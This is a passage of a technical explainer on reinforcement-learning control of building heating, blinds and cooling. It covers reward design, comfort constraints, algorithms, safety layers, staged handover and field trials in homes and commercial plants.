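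In simulation, Manjavacas and colleagues let the policy control the water temperature, the valves for each room, or both. The results were similar, and they chose both because it gave the policy the most control. But every added device multiplies the number of possible actions. *Exploring Deep Reinforcement Learning for Holistic Smart Building Control* (Ding, Cerpa and Du, 2023) simulated a controller called OCTOPUS with 66 temperature settings and 33 positions each for lamps, blinds and windows, which makes 2,371,842 combinations.

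The right time step differs between devices. In a preliminary simulation of a smaller house, Manjavacas and colleagues found no substantial improvement from deciding every 5 minutes instead of every 30, and the shorter step risked wearing out the heat pump with frequent starts. Lights need to come on as soon as someone enters a dark room, so even the 15 minutes that OCTOPUS takes between decisions is too long. If one policy controls all three systems, it can set a target brightness at each step while a motion sensor switches the lights.

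### Pricing discomfort

A slightly lower setpoint might save 2 kWh of electricity in an evening, worth €0.60 at €0.30 per kWh, but leave the room 1 °C too cool for three hours, or three degree-hours. The policy chooses the lower setpoint only if the reward prices discomfort below €0.20 per degree-hour. The discomfort weight in a reward always sets a price of this kind, even if the designer has never worked it out in euros.

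The policy also depends on how the discomfort penalty grows with the temperature error. If the penalty is proportional to the error, three hours at 1 °C too cold are as bad as one hour at 3 °C too cold. If the error is squared, the one hour is three times as bad as the three hours together. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, combine the two in the scoring rule for a contest between simulated controllers. Their penalty is proportional up to 5 °C outside the comfort band and quadratic beyond that, so a policy cannot gain by leaving a room far outside the band.

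Most reward functions apply no penalty inside the comfort band, so a policy trained to save energy drifts to the edge of the band. OCTOPUS received no penalty while the predicted mean vote (PMV) stayed between −0.5 and +0.5. In simulated Januaries its PMV averaged −0.36, against −0.13 under the building's existing rules, and the shift was always towards a cooler room. The standard formula predicts that 7.7 per cent of people will be dissatisfied at −0.36 and 5.4 per cent at −0.13, which is a small difference.

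Manjavacas and colleagues built a different compromise into their reward:

$$r = -\left[\,w_C\,v_t + \frac{w_E\,P_t}{\sqrt{1+v_t}}\,\right]$$

$P_t$ is the heat pump's power, $v_t$ is the average number of degrees the zones are outside their comfort bands, and $w_E$ and $w_C$ are the weights on energy and comfort. When the zones are on average 3 °C outside their bands, the square root equals 2 and the energy penalty halves. The policy can then heat a cold house without much regard to energy use, and it saves energy mainly when people are already comfortable.

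Many designers add a third penalty, for changing settings too often. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) penalised every change of fan speed in a simulated seven-zone office. With this penalty, their controller used 11.2 per cent less energy than the best competing controller and cut the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) by 44.2 per cent. Part of this advantage arose because the penalty made the competing controllers perform worse. Without it, the advantages were still large, at about 8 and 28 per cent, and these figures are a fairer measure of the method.

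Changing a reward weight does not always have the expected effect. When Ding and colleagues raised the energy weight tenfold, energy consumption fell by only 3 per cent. When they doubled the energy weight and tripled the weight on thermal comfort, consumption fell by almost 10 per cent. They suspect that training got stuck on mediocre policies. Liebeskind and colleagues searched for the best training settings separately at every weight, and found that energy use rises and discomfort falls fairly steadily as the weight on comfort increases. An odd result from one set of weights may therefore be caused by the training rather than the building.

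### Comfort as a cost or as a constraint

Instead of pricing discomfort, a designer can forbid it. The controller then minimises energy subject to the room staying within its comfort band. The usual way to train a network on such a rule is to attach a price $\lambda$ to violations, called a Lagrange multiplier, and let the training adjust it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

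Here $\hat J_c$ is the estimated total violation under the current policy, $d$ is the violation the designer tolerates, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. "Clip" keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. Within those limits, $\lambda$ rises when the estimated violation is above $d$ and falls when it is below.

Liebeskind and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated 192 m² Brussels house with a heat pump and floor heating. They used model predictive control (MPC) and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, one of them soft actor-critic (SAC). For the cost version, they tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. The table gives averages over three 14-day test periods, with discomfort in degree-hours outside the band.

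| Controller | Treatment of comfort | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback loop | tracks a setpoint | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | cost, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | cost, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| MPC | constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | constraint | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| SAC | cost, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |

No controller kept the house within the band all the time. Some violations were unavoidable because the house could start a test outside the band and had no cooling. Because the researchers had set the allowance $d$ to zero, the multiplier could only rise. It ended every run at its upper limit of 100, so the constraint had become a penalty with a very high weight.

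The weights are easier to judge in money. For a house of this size and electricity at €0.30 per kWh, a weight of $w$ is equivalent to about €1.20 × $w$ per degree-hour. Energy use responded most to weights between 0.05 and 0.4, or 6 to 48 cents, so a designer's guess makes the most difference in this range. The €0.20 in the evening example falls in the middle of it. At the lowest weights, the cheapest policy was not to heat at all. A weight of 100 is equivalent to €120 per degree-hour. Moving from SAC with weight 2 to SAC with a constraint took about 24 kWh, or about €7, for each degree-hour avoided, which few households would choose to pay.

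At weight 2 the three algorithms differed by at most 2 per cent in energy use, although MPC had half the discomfort. Replacing the weighted discomfort penalty with a constraint changed energy use by 7 to 33 per cent. The study covers one simulated house with perfect forecasts, but it suggests that designers should spend less time comparing algorithms and more on the comfort term. The advantage of a constraint with a realistic allowance is that a household can understand "no more than ten degree-hours a fortnight" more easily than a weight of 0.17. However, training enforces the limit only on average, so a hard limit needs separate code, such as a safety layer.

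### How blinds, lights and heating interact

Suppose the south-facing window in the example house admits 1,000 W of heat at noon on a sunny winter day. Lowering the blind stops the glare but keeps out 700 W of that heat, and the occupants then need 100 W of electric light. The lamps give off 100 W of heat, so the heat pump has to supply the remaining 600 W. If it delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, it uses 200 W, so lowering the blind raises electricity use by 300 W in total.

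In July the same blind saves electricity. An equally efficient air conditioner has 600 W less heat to remove, which saves 200 W, but the lamps use 100 W, so the net saving is 100 W. If the room is empty, the lamps can stay off and the saving rises to 233 W. The right blind position therefore depends on the season, the equipment and whether anyone is in the room, and three separate controllers would each account for only part of this calculation.

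Ding and colleagues found the same conflict when they simulated a small office in Merced, California, in October with the heating and cooling off. The open blind gave enough daylight for most of the day but raised the PMV from 1.45 to 1.75 in a room that was already too warm. OCTOPUS deals with such conflicts by combining energy, thermal comfort, light level and carbon dioxide in one reward and controlling all four systems together.

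### A value-based algorithm: the branching Q-network

An ordinary deep Q-network has one output for each action, so OCTOPUS would have needed over two million. It uses a branching dueling Q-network instead. Shared layers first process the readings. One output then estimates $V(s)$, the value of the current state, and four branches estimate how much better or worse each setting of each device is than that device's average. For device $d$ with $n$ settings, the value of setting $a_d$ is

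$$Q_d(s,a_d) = V(s) + \Big(A_d(s,a_d) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'_d} A_d(s,a'_d)\Big)$$

where $A_d$ is the branch's output, called the advantage. The network needs 66 + 33 + 33 + 33 = 165 branch outputs and one for the state.

For example, suppose $V(s) = -3.0$ and the heating branch has advantages of −0.4 for off, 0.1 for half power and 0.6 for full power. Subtracting their average, 0.1, from each advantage and adding $V(s)$ gives values of −3.5, −3.0 and −2.5, so the controller picks full power. It picks the blind position in the same way, using the blind branch's advantages.

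During training the controller sometimes tries settings near the ones it rates best. Like the ordinary deep Q-network, it learns from remembered steps, comparing its estimates with the target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} Q_d^-\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'_d} Q_d(s',a'_d)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of devices, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $Q^-$ is an older copy of the network. The current network picks the best next setting for each device, and the older copy values it, which reduces the tendency to overestimate. Finally, the training adjusts the weights to bring all four branches closer to $y$.

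Using separate branches reduces the number of outputs, but each branch selects its action independently of the others. If "blind down, lamp on" and "blind up, lamp off" are equally good, the blind branch can select "down" while the lamp branch selects "off", leaving someone in the dark. The shared layers make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

In simulations of January and July in Merced and Chicago, OCTOPUS used 14.26 per cent less energy than the existing rules and 8.1 per cent less than an earlier deep controller that handled only heating and cooling. Of the 14.26 points, 6.16 came from heating and cooling, 2.73 from lighting, 1.93 from blinds and 3.44 from windows, which helped only in July. The existing rules and the earlier controller both kept the lights on and the blinds closed, so a simple daylight sensor might have achieved part of the lighting saving. Ding and colleagues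 did not test OCTOPUS in the real building, which had no motorised blinds or windows that they could use.

### An actor-critic algorithm: proximal policy optimization

Actor-critic methods train two networks. The actor is the policy itself and gives a probability for each action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and its only job is to help train the actor. Schubnel, Carrillo and colleagues (2020), in *A hybrid learning method for system identification and optimal control*, used one such method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to control the blinds of a simulated Swiss office building with 100 rooms. Each blind had five positions. Training repeated the following steps:

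1. Twenty copies of the actor each run a room for ten simulated days, choosing positions at random according to the actor's probabilities.
2. For every step, the algorithm works out the advantage $\hat A_t$, which is how much better things went than the critic had predicted.
3. It adjusts the actor to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.
4. It adjusts the critic to predict the observed rewards more accurately.
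5. It discards the data and starts again with the new actor.

In the third step, PPO limits how far the policy can move at once. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. If the actor closed a blind with probability 0.20 and the afternoon went better than predicted, the formula rewards raising that probability to 0.24 but no further. A few lucky afternoons therefore cannot overturn the whole policy.

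Schubnel and colleagues repeated the cycle 250 to 500 times, a total of 137 to 274 years of simulated operation. Other actor-critic methods, such as SAC and the related truncated quantile critics (TQC), keep old data and reuse it. In the simulations for the Madrid house, both learned from fewer days than PPO and ended with better policies, and the researchers installed the TQC policy.

### Blinds that stay closed

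The best way to keep a glass building cool in summer is never to open the blinds. Schubnel and colleagues foresaw that a policy rewarded only for temperature would learn this, so they added a penalty for time spent closed:

$$r = 1 - \alpha_T (T-23)^2 - \alpha_c\, t_{\text{closed}}^2 - \alpha_{\max}\max(T-26,0)^2 - \alpha_{\min}\max(19.5-T,0)^2$$

$T$ is the room temperature, $t_{\text{closed}}$ is how long the blind has been closed in the past 24 hours, and the $\alpha$ terms are weights.

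The learned controller closed the blinds for an average of 3.26 hours a day. A rule that responded to sunlight and room temperature closed them for 1.11 hours, and another rule closed them for a fixed four hours. On the hottest days, half the rooms under the learned controller had their blinds closed for more than about six hours, which the researchers concede may be too long. In the version of the simulation closest to the real building, the learned controller with the fewest hot rooms had 408 room-days above 26 °C, against 519 for the sunlight rule, but 360 room-days below 20 °C, against 171. Occupants would therefore have been more comfortable in summer and somewhat less comfortable in cooler weather.

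The reward has no term for glare, daylight, the view or electric lighting, and uses the time the blinds are closed as a proxy for all of them. Because the building did not measure occupancy, the reward penalizes an hour with the blinds closed equally whether the room is full or empty. An alternative is to ask occupants how satisfied they are. *A data-driven personalized smart lighting recommender system* (2021) describes an earlier Q-learning system that used this feedback, but it depended on people to keep supplying it.

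The building's operator did not allow a test with real blinds, so nobody knows how often the staff would have raised them again.

### From simulation and logged data to the building

Training takes centuries of simulated time, so the policy has to learn on a model of the building. Logged data alone rarely produce a good model. The Swiss building had always stayed near 23 °C, and its records held little information about how a room responds to unusual commands. Schubnel and colleagues therefore trained a network on a crude physical simulation first, then retrained it briefly on four months of records. The better versions predicted room temperatures over the following autumn with a typical error of about 0.6 °C. The researchers trained each controller on several versions of the model so that it could not exploit the mistakes of any one, then tested it on two versions not used in its training.

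Manjavacas and colleagues used a detailed simulation of the Madrid house and added random disturbances to the weather. To imitate occupants, they gave each zone's setpoint a 5 per cent chance of changing at random every half hour. This averages more than two changes per zone per day, whereas the real occupants rarely changed their settings. The policy learned from these changes to follow a new setpoint, but it could not learn from them when people are likely to want one.

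Unlike the simulated occupants, the real ones also reacted to the heating. A heated floor takes hours to respond, and some occupants turned the setpoint up again when nothing seemed to happen. A controller that treats each of these adjustments as a separate preference would overestimate how warm the occupants want to be. The policy kept the house mostly within its limits, but the trial took place in mild weather and did not include a conventional controller for comparison.

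A policy trained for one house rarely works well in another. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles to wider use. Their contest, which accepts entries until January 2027, scores policies on six simulated buildings that entrants have not seen.

### Where the opacity comes from

A blind controller with 12 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 5 outputs, one for each blind position, has 5,317 parameters. Each unit has one weight per input and one constant, so the layers contain 12 × 64 + 64 = 832, 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 and 64 × 5 + 5 = 325 parameters. No occupant's habit can be read from any single parameter. If someone often comes home early on Tuesdays, training may have slightly shifted hundreds of parameters that also encode other things. The heating policies of Liebeskind and colleagues are larger, with 72,704 weights each.

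Liebeskind and colleagues trained SAC five times with the same reward at weight 2, changing only the random starting point, and discomfort varied by almost half its average. Someone who knew the algorithm, the reward and the training data still could not have predicted how much discomfort a particular copy would cause in a household.

A controller trained with an actor-critic method needs only the actor to run, so the critic's estimates usually stay with the developer. The installed controller can then give the probability of lowering a blind, but not how much worse it would have been to leave it up. A Q-network holds such estimates, but they are in units of reward and their accuracy depends on the training. These limits are one reason some researchers convert trained networks into small decision trees.

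### Following habits that change

A policy can respond to a new routine without further training if its inputs reveal the change. The controller that Yang and colleagues tested uses a second network to predict occupancy and temperatures over the next few steps. In their simulated office, the controller started cooling before people arrived and increased the cooling before they got up and began walking around. But the prediction network stayed fixed while the policy learned. If the staff adopted a routine the network had never seen, its predictions would get worse until someone retrained it.

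Retraining a controller requires choosing how much past data to keep. Suppose an occupant starts working from home on Tuesdays, and the controller learns from the past year of data. After four weeks, only 4 of the 52 Tuesdays in that data show the new routine, so the controller still trains mostly on the old one. If it keeps only four weeks of data, it adapts within a month. But by July that data includes no winter days, and updates based on summer days can overwrite what the controller had learned about heating.

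This loss, known as catastrophic forgetting, happens because the policy uses the same weights in every situation, and training adjusts them to fit the latest data with no check on how this affects older cases. Most remedies are additions to existing algorithms. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead examines whether some classes of algorithm are inherently less prone to it, though its test case is automated parking.

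Bekal, Ghareeb and Pujari (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control*, used a simulated heat pump to test a way of preserving what a controller has learned when it trains on a new task. A hypernetwork generates the weights of a second network, which predicts how the house will respond. While the hypernetwork learns a new task, training penalises it for changing the weights it generates for earlier tasks. When the researchers returned to the first task after training on a second, the controller performed well again within five training episodes.

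The controller recovered quickly, but it still had to relearn because its policy started from scratch for each task and only the model of the house carried over. The tasks also differed in which parts of the heat pump the controller could command, and the researchers labelled each task. A household's habits change gradually and without labels, so a controller would first have to decide whether someone who stays home three Tuesdays in a row has a new routine or is just ill.

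### One reward for people who disagree

The reward has to combine every occupant's comfort into one number, and how it does so determines who is uncomfortable. In an office shared by three people, for example, two might prefer 21 °C and the third 24 °C. If energy use is ignored, a reward that penalizes the sum of the temperature errors is highest at 21 °C, which leaves the third person 3 °C too cold. Penalizing the sum of squared errors moves the best temperature to 22 °C, and penalizing only the largest error moves it to 22.5 °C. All three are reasonable definitions of comfort, but the occupants will probably never learn which one the designer chose.

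Averages can hide individual discomfort in the same way. Yang and colleagues score comfort by the mean PPD over everyone in the building, so a improvement for ten people can outweigh a serious problem for one. The Madrid reward averages over zones, so if one of seven zones is 2 °C too cold and the rest are fine, the average violation is only 0.29 °C. In the simulated winter, most of the violations were in a single bedroom, which was at times 2 °C below its lower limit.

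When people have separate rooms, it helps to give each room its own limits and its own term in the reward. In shared rooms, designers can at least choose deliberately how to weight different people's comfort. *OccuReward* (2026) uses a language model to help shape the reward so that comfort is more equal between demographic groups. Its simulated occupants have profiles that draw on a large database of comfort votes.

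A reward that counts overrides weights occupants by how often they override the controller, although nobody chose that weighting. A person who corrects the thermostat five times a day has five times the influence of a colleague who corrects it once, and someone who puts on a jumper instead has none.

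## Keeping occupants safe and comfortable while the controller learns

A reward that penalises discomfort discourages the controller from letting a room get cold but does not prevent it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that such penalties give no guarantees at any single step, and occupants remember one freezing night even if the monthly average was good. Designers therefore add protections outside the reward.

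| What can go wrong | Typical cause | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Cold or overheated rooms | An untrained policy or a wrong model of the building | Imitation of the old controller; fixed limits on setpoints |
| Equipment wear | Frequent starts, stops and valve movements | Minimum running times; limits on the size of each change |
| Bad sensor data | A sensor that drifts, sticks or fails | Range checks; excluding doubtful readings from training |
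| Lost communication | A command or reading that never arrives | Confirmation of each command; fallback to local control |
| Strange behaviour in new conditions | Gaps in the training data | Staged handover; a switch back to the old controller |

### Starting from the old controller

An untrained policy has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them leave people cold. Imitation learning reduces this risk by first training the new controller to reproduce what the existing one did. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, used it to prepare a controller called Ibex-RL for an occupied house in Indiana. Training on a month of past records minimised

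$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_t \Big[(x_{t+1} - x^*_{t+1})^2 + \lambda\,\lVert u_t - u^*_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $x$ is the recorded indoor temperature, $u$ is the recorded heating power, and the starred quantities are the new controller's predictions and choices for the same $M$ hours. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1,000, which put most of the weight on copying the old controller's actions.

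Imitating the old controller makes it harder to model the house. As with the Swiss office building, records from a house kept at a steady temperature contain little information about how it responds to heating. Varying the temperature on purpose would have improved the model, but the records would then no longer have shown the old controller's normal behaviour. Mulayim and colleagues accepted a poorer model so that they could imitate the old controller faithfully.

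Records can also mislead about cause and effect. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the chilled-water valves that cool hotel rooms. The existing controls opened the valves when rooms were hot, so a simulator built from the records could link open valves with hot rooms without showing that opening a valve cools the room. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened.

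The team eventually dropped the simulator. The newer version learns each night from recorded steps, with a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from the policy already in use. In a 60-day replay, a version without these safeguards chose valve positions that drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from those of the existing controls.

### Bounded actions and the safety layer

A safety layer checks every command after the policy has produced it. The hotel system limits how far a valve can move in one five-minute cycle:

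$$\bar a_t = \text{clip}\big(\bar a_{t-1} + \text{clip}(a_t - \bar a_{t-1},\,-10,\,10),\;0,\;100\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the policy's output in per cent, and $\bar a_t$ is the command after the limit. If the valve is 30 per cent open and the policy outputs 90, the command is 40, and the valve takes six cycles to reach 90. The starting point, $\bar a_{t-1}$, is the last command the equipment carried out, whichever controller issued it, so the valve cannot jump when the policy takes over. Under a further rule, the valve holds its position for three cycles and does not move for changes of less than 2 per cent. Training cannot weaken these rules because they contain no learned parameters.

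The limit slows good actions as much as bad ones. If a meeting room fills up suddenly, the valve still needs about half an hour to open from 30 to 90 per cent. The limit also applies only to the valve, so the room can overheat even when every command complies.

A more elaborate safety layer replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a power-network study in which such a layer still allowed small violations, and they conclude that the layer needs its own fallback.

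A controller that keeps learning can learn from bad sensor readings, so these need separate treatment. In the hotel system, the network that forecasts temperatures rejects impossible values and limits how far any one reading can shift its weights. In the recorded data, three one-cycle spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C disturbed the forecasts for at most nine cycles, or 45 minutes. A sensor that slowly drifts by one degree is harder to catch because each of its readings is plausible.

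### Fallback and staged handover

If the safety layer cannot find an acceptable command, or the policy stops responding, a fallback controller takes over, usually the old thermostat or rule-based system. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) proposes a general method, not specific to buildings, in which the learned policy improves performance and the fallback guarantees that the system reaches its goal. The method assumes that the fallback is already certain to reach that goal, but an ordinary thermostat cannot guarantee the set temperature on a night when the heat pump cannot keep up.

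Google handed over control of its data-centre cooling to a learned system in stages. From 2016, the system recommended settings and operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators then asked for the system to apply settings directly, because doing it themselves took too much effort. Google's local control system checked each command against its own limits, and operators could return to the old rules at any time. The engineers initially kept the learned system within a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings for greater safety.

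The hotel controller is at an earlier stage. Since 19 September 2026 it has run in shadow mode on 104 units, calculating commands that the equipment does not carry out. This has already revealed that fans were off in 23 per cent of the cycles of one type of unit, although the training records showed them always on. The policy also swung between extreme valve positions on a class of units absent from its training. Software tests also showed that 78 of the 104 units were labelled "active" while the system was still withholding their commands.

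Shadow mode cannot show whether guests would be comfortable, because the controller's commands are not carried out. Ali and colleagues state that they do not yet have measured comfort or energy results for the controller. Their rules for the next stage also look loose. A unit can move to active control after five hours with a predicted violation rate below 40 per cent, and it returns to shadow mode automatically only when the measured rate reaches 60 per cent.

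### Field tests in homes before Indiana

*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers and concluded that field tests of advanced heating and cooling control are rare. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier peer-reviewed experiments with reinforcement learning in homes, totalling 43 days of testing.

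| Place and year | Days | Equipment | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2016 | 3 | Air conditioning in a test room | Better use of solar power |
| Knoxville, 2020 | 5 | Two-zone air conditioning in a detached house | 11–21% lower cost than a simulated baseline |
| Dübendorf, 2022 | 5 | Floor heating in one module of a demonstration building | 27% less energy |
| Dübendorf, 2025 | 30 | Ceiling heating in one module of a demonstration building | 26–32% less energy |

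A 2018 project by Kazmi and others controlled water tanks and heat pumps in 20 houses, so the count seems to leave out hot water. The Madrid trial has since added nearly two weeks.

The savings reported from Dübendorf may be overstated, because each test controlled one part of a larger building. When a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, and their heating has to replace the lost heat. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulated a controller running a quarter of a building for five cold days. Heating that quarter cost $1.83 less, a saving of 18 per cent, but heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the building as a whole saved $0.62, or about 1.5 per cent.

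If energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the error relative to the true saving is

$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled zone and its neighbours, and $\alpha_{10}$ how easily it passes outdoors. For an interior room with no outside wall, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the whole apparent saving is an illusion. Of the 80 commercial field papers they considered, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this effect.

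### The Indiana house trial

The Indiana trial avoided this problem by controlling a whole house, a detached 208 m² home from the 1920s with an air-to-air heat pump and electric backup heaters. Mulayim and colleagues compared Ibex-RL with a model predictive control (MPC) system, running each for about a month. Both planned 24 hours ahead in one-hour steps and sent setpoints to the heat pump's thermostat. The occupants had asked for 18 °C from midnight to 06:00 and 20 °C for the rest of the day, an average of 19.5 °C.

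| | Ordinary thermostat control | MPC | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable days | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Saving, adjusted for indoor temperature as well (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Mean indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Mean predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
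| Highest PPD | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% |

To calculate the savings, the researchers fitted a straight line to each controller's daily electricity use:

$$E \approx \beta\,(x - x_0), \qquad \text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\beta_{\text{new}}}{\beta_{\text{old}}}$$

In the first comparison, $x$ is the outdoor temperature, so the measured saving includes energy saved by letting the house cool down. In the second, $x$ is the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature, so the saving comes only from running the equipment more efficiently. In that comparison, ordinary control used 5.09 kWh a day per degree of difference and Ibex-RL used 4.68, or 8 per cent less.

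More than half of Ibex-RL's apparent saving therefore came from cooler rooms. Ordinary control had kept the house 0.4 °C above the occupants' average preference, so some of the cooling was what they had asked for, but Ibex-RL kept it 1.2 °C below that preference. On one cold day, Ibex-RL used 79.4 kWh while generally holding the house one to two degrees below the requested temperature. On similar days, MPC used 85 kWh and ordinary control used 92.9 kWh.

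The MPC system adjusted its penalty for discomfort every 12 hours to keep the PPD at about 10 per cent or less, while Ibex-RL used a fixed penalty. The comfort gap therefore does not show that reinforcement learning is inherently worse at keeping occupants comfortable.

A safety layer blocked any setpoint below 17 °C for both controllers. It limited the setpoint rather than the room temperature, so it could not have kept the house warm if the heat pump had failed. It also did not prevent temperatures that were safe but uncomfortable.

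Occupants could fill in a short survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the Ibex-RL month. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become quite cold and the controller was still adapting. The other two came on 13 and 15 February, when the setpoint and the measured temperature were both 18 °C, the occupants' stated preference for that time.

Those two reports have several possible explanations. The schedule set the temperature to 18 °C only between midnight and 06:00, so the person was probably awake when the household had expected to be asleep. The temperature sensor was also in the return-air duct, where air from the whole house mixes, and the person's room may have been colder. A controller that assumes the stated preference is correct would have counted both moments as perfectly comfortable.

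The evidence is limited because it comes from one house, with 23 usable days for each new controller. The data for ordinary control and MPC come from the winter of 2022–23, and those for Ibex-RL from early 2025. The analysis adjusts for temperature but not for differences in sunshine, wind or the household's habits. Both controllers very probably saved energy compared with ordinary control, but it is impossible to tell from the data which saved more. The survey was voluntary, so days without a report are only weak evidence that the occupants were comfortable.

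Communication was also a practical problem. Failures of outside services or sensors interrupted Ibex-RL five times, for a total of about seven days, and each failure took between half a day and two days of work to fix. When a command gets lost, a house run by an MPC system with a fixed model misses one adjustment, but a learning controller may record the command as carried out and learn from a result the command did not cause. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using a step for training.

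Setting up Ibex-RL in another house would take an estimated six working days, compared with nine for the researchers' MPC system. At US rates, even one day of this work could cost more than $1,000, equal to several years of energy savings in a typical home.

### What the learned parameters showed

Ibex-RL was not a deep policy. It planned with a thermal model much like the one-room equation for the example house, and learned the model's parameters from data:

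$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_m - T}{R_m} + \frac{T_o - T}{R_o} + \text{COP}\,P_{hp} + \eta\,P_b + A\,I$$

$T_m$ is the temperature of the walls, floors and other heavy parts of the house. $R_m$ is the resistance to heat flow between the indoor air and those parts, and $R_o$ is the resistance between the indoor air and the outdoors. $P_{hp}$ and $P_b$ are the electrical power of the heat pump and the backup heater. COP is the heat the pump delivers per unit of electricity, and $\eta$ is the backup heater's efficiency. $I$ is the strength of the sunlight, and $A$ is the effective area through which it warms the house. The controller had nine learned parameters, including three weights that set the penalties for temperature errors, heat-pump power and backup power.

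During the month, $A$ drifted below zero, which implies that sunshine cools the house. For example, with $A = -0.5$ m² and sunlight of 0.6 kW/m², the model would predict that the sun removes 0.3 kW of heat. A controller planning with that model would heat more than necessary before a sunny morning.

The weight on heat-pump power quickly fell to zero, so the controller no longer penalized the heat pump's electricity use when planning. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

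Other parameters also looked doubtful. The initial $T_m$ was 26.25 °C in Ibex-RL and 20.6 °C in the MPC model, and Ibex-RL's estimate of $R_o$ was about half the MPC value. At 19 °C indoors and −5 °C outdoors, ignoring heat from the sun and appliances, the published parameters imply that the house needs about 15.7 kW of heat according to Ibex-RL and 10.3 kW according to the MPC model.

Mulayim and colleagues suggest two causes. The controller never deliberately varied the temperature to learn about the house. It also planned heating power but could send the thermostat only a setpoint, rounded to half a degree. The thermostat used its own sensor and often switched the heating off early. The training data therefore paired planned actions with results those actions had not produced.

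The fault was visible because $A$ represents an area, which cannot be negative. Ibex-RL saved energy despite the error, so no one would have noticed it from the electricity bill. In a neural network, an engineer could not have found the mistake by looking at any single weight. They could still have found it by changing the sunlight input and watching the predicted temperature, but only if they had thought to run that test.

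Readable parameters can still leave a fault unexplained. Everyone could see that the heat-pump weight was zero, but nobody could say why. Forcing $A$ to stay positive would have removed the symptom without correcting the faulty training data.

### Two commercial cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a neural-network controller in real buildings. Google DeepMind worked on the project with Trane, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. In one three-month trial, the controller ran the cooling plant for several buildings on a university campus. A second three-month trial took place in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller saved about 9 per cent of energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

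This comparison was stronger than the one in Indiana. The new controller and Trane's rules ran on alternate days, so the weather was similar for both. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The engineers had also tuned Trane's rules beforehand, which made them harder to improve on.

Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings. There were 59 rules about the settings themselves, such as the permitted range of a setpoint, and the controller could guarantee to obey them. Another 24 rules concerned later measurements, such as the temperature of the chilled water. For these it relied on the predictions of ten neural networks and kept a combination only if

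$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the disagreement between the networks, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ was 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.0 °C. A combination with a prediction of 6.8 °C and a disagreement of 0.1 °C passes. One with a prediction of 6.7 °C and a disagreement of 0.4 °C fails, although its predicted temperature is lower. The check works only if the networks know when they are unsure, and all ten can be wrong in the same way.

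Chillers, the large machines that cool the water, wear out if they start and stop too often, so one rule allowed each to switch at most once every two hours. Planning that far ahead was difficult for the networks, so the team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run.

The old rules stayed in effect until an operator switched the new controller on. They took over again automatically if a measurement went too far past a limit or if no combination of settings passed all the checks. The second problem happened several times because some of the checks conflicted. Either company could also switch the controller off, but only a person at Trane could switch it back on.

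The old rules had rarely varied some settings, so the networks learned to ignore those settings and predict energy use from the other readings. Ordinary accuracy scores missed this fault because the predictions fitted past data well, but they were useless for choosing an action. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use moved as engineers expected. They turned several dozen of these expectations into automatic tests, which became the main basis for deciding whether to install a new version. The same kind of test could reveal a network that wrongly predicts that sunshine will cool a house.

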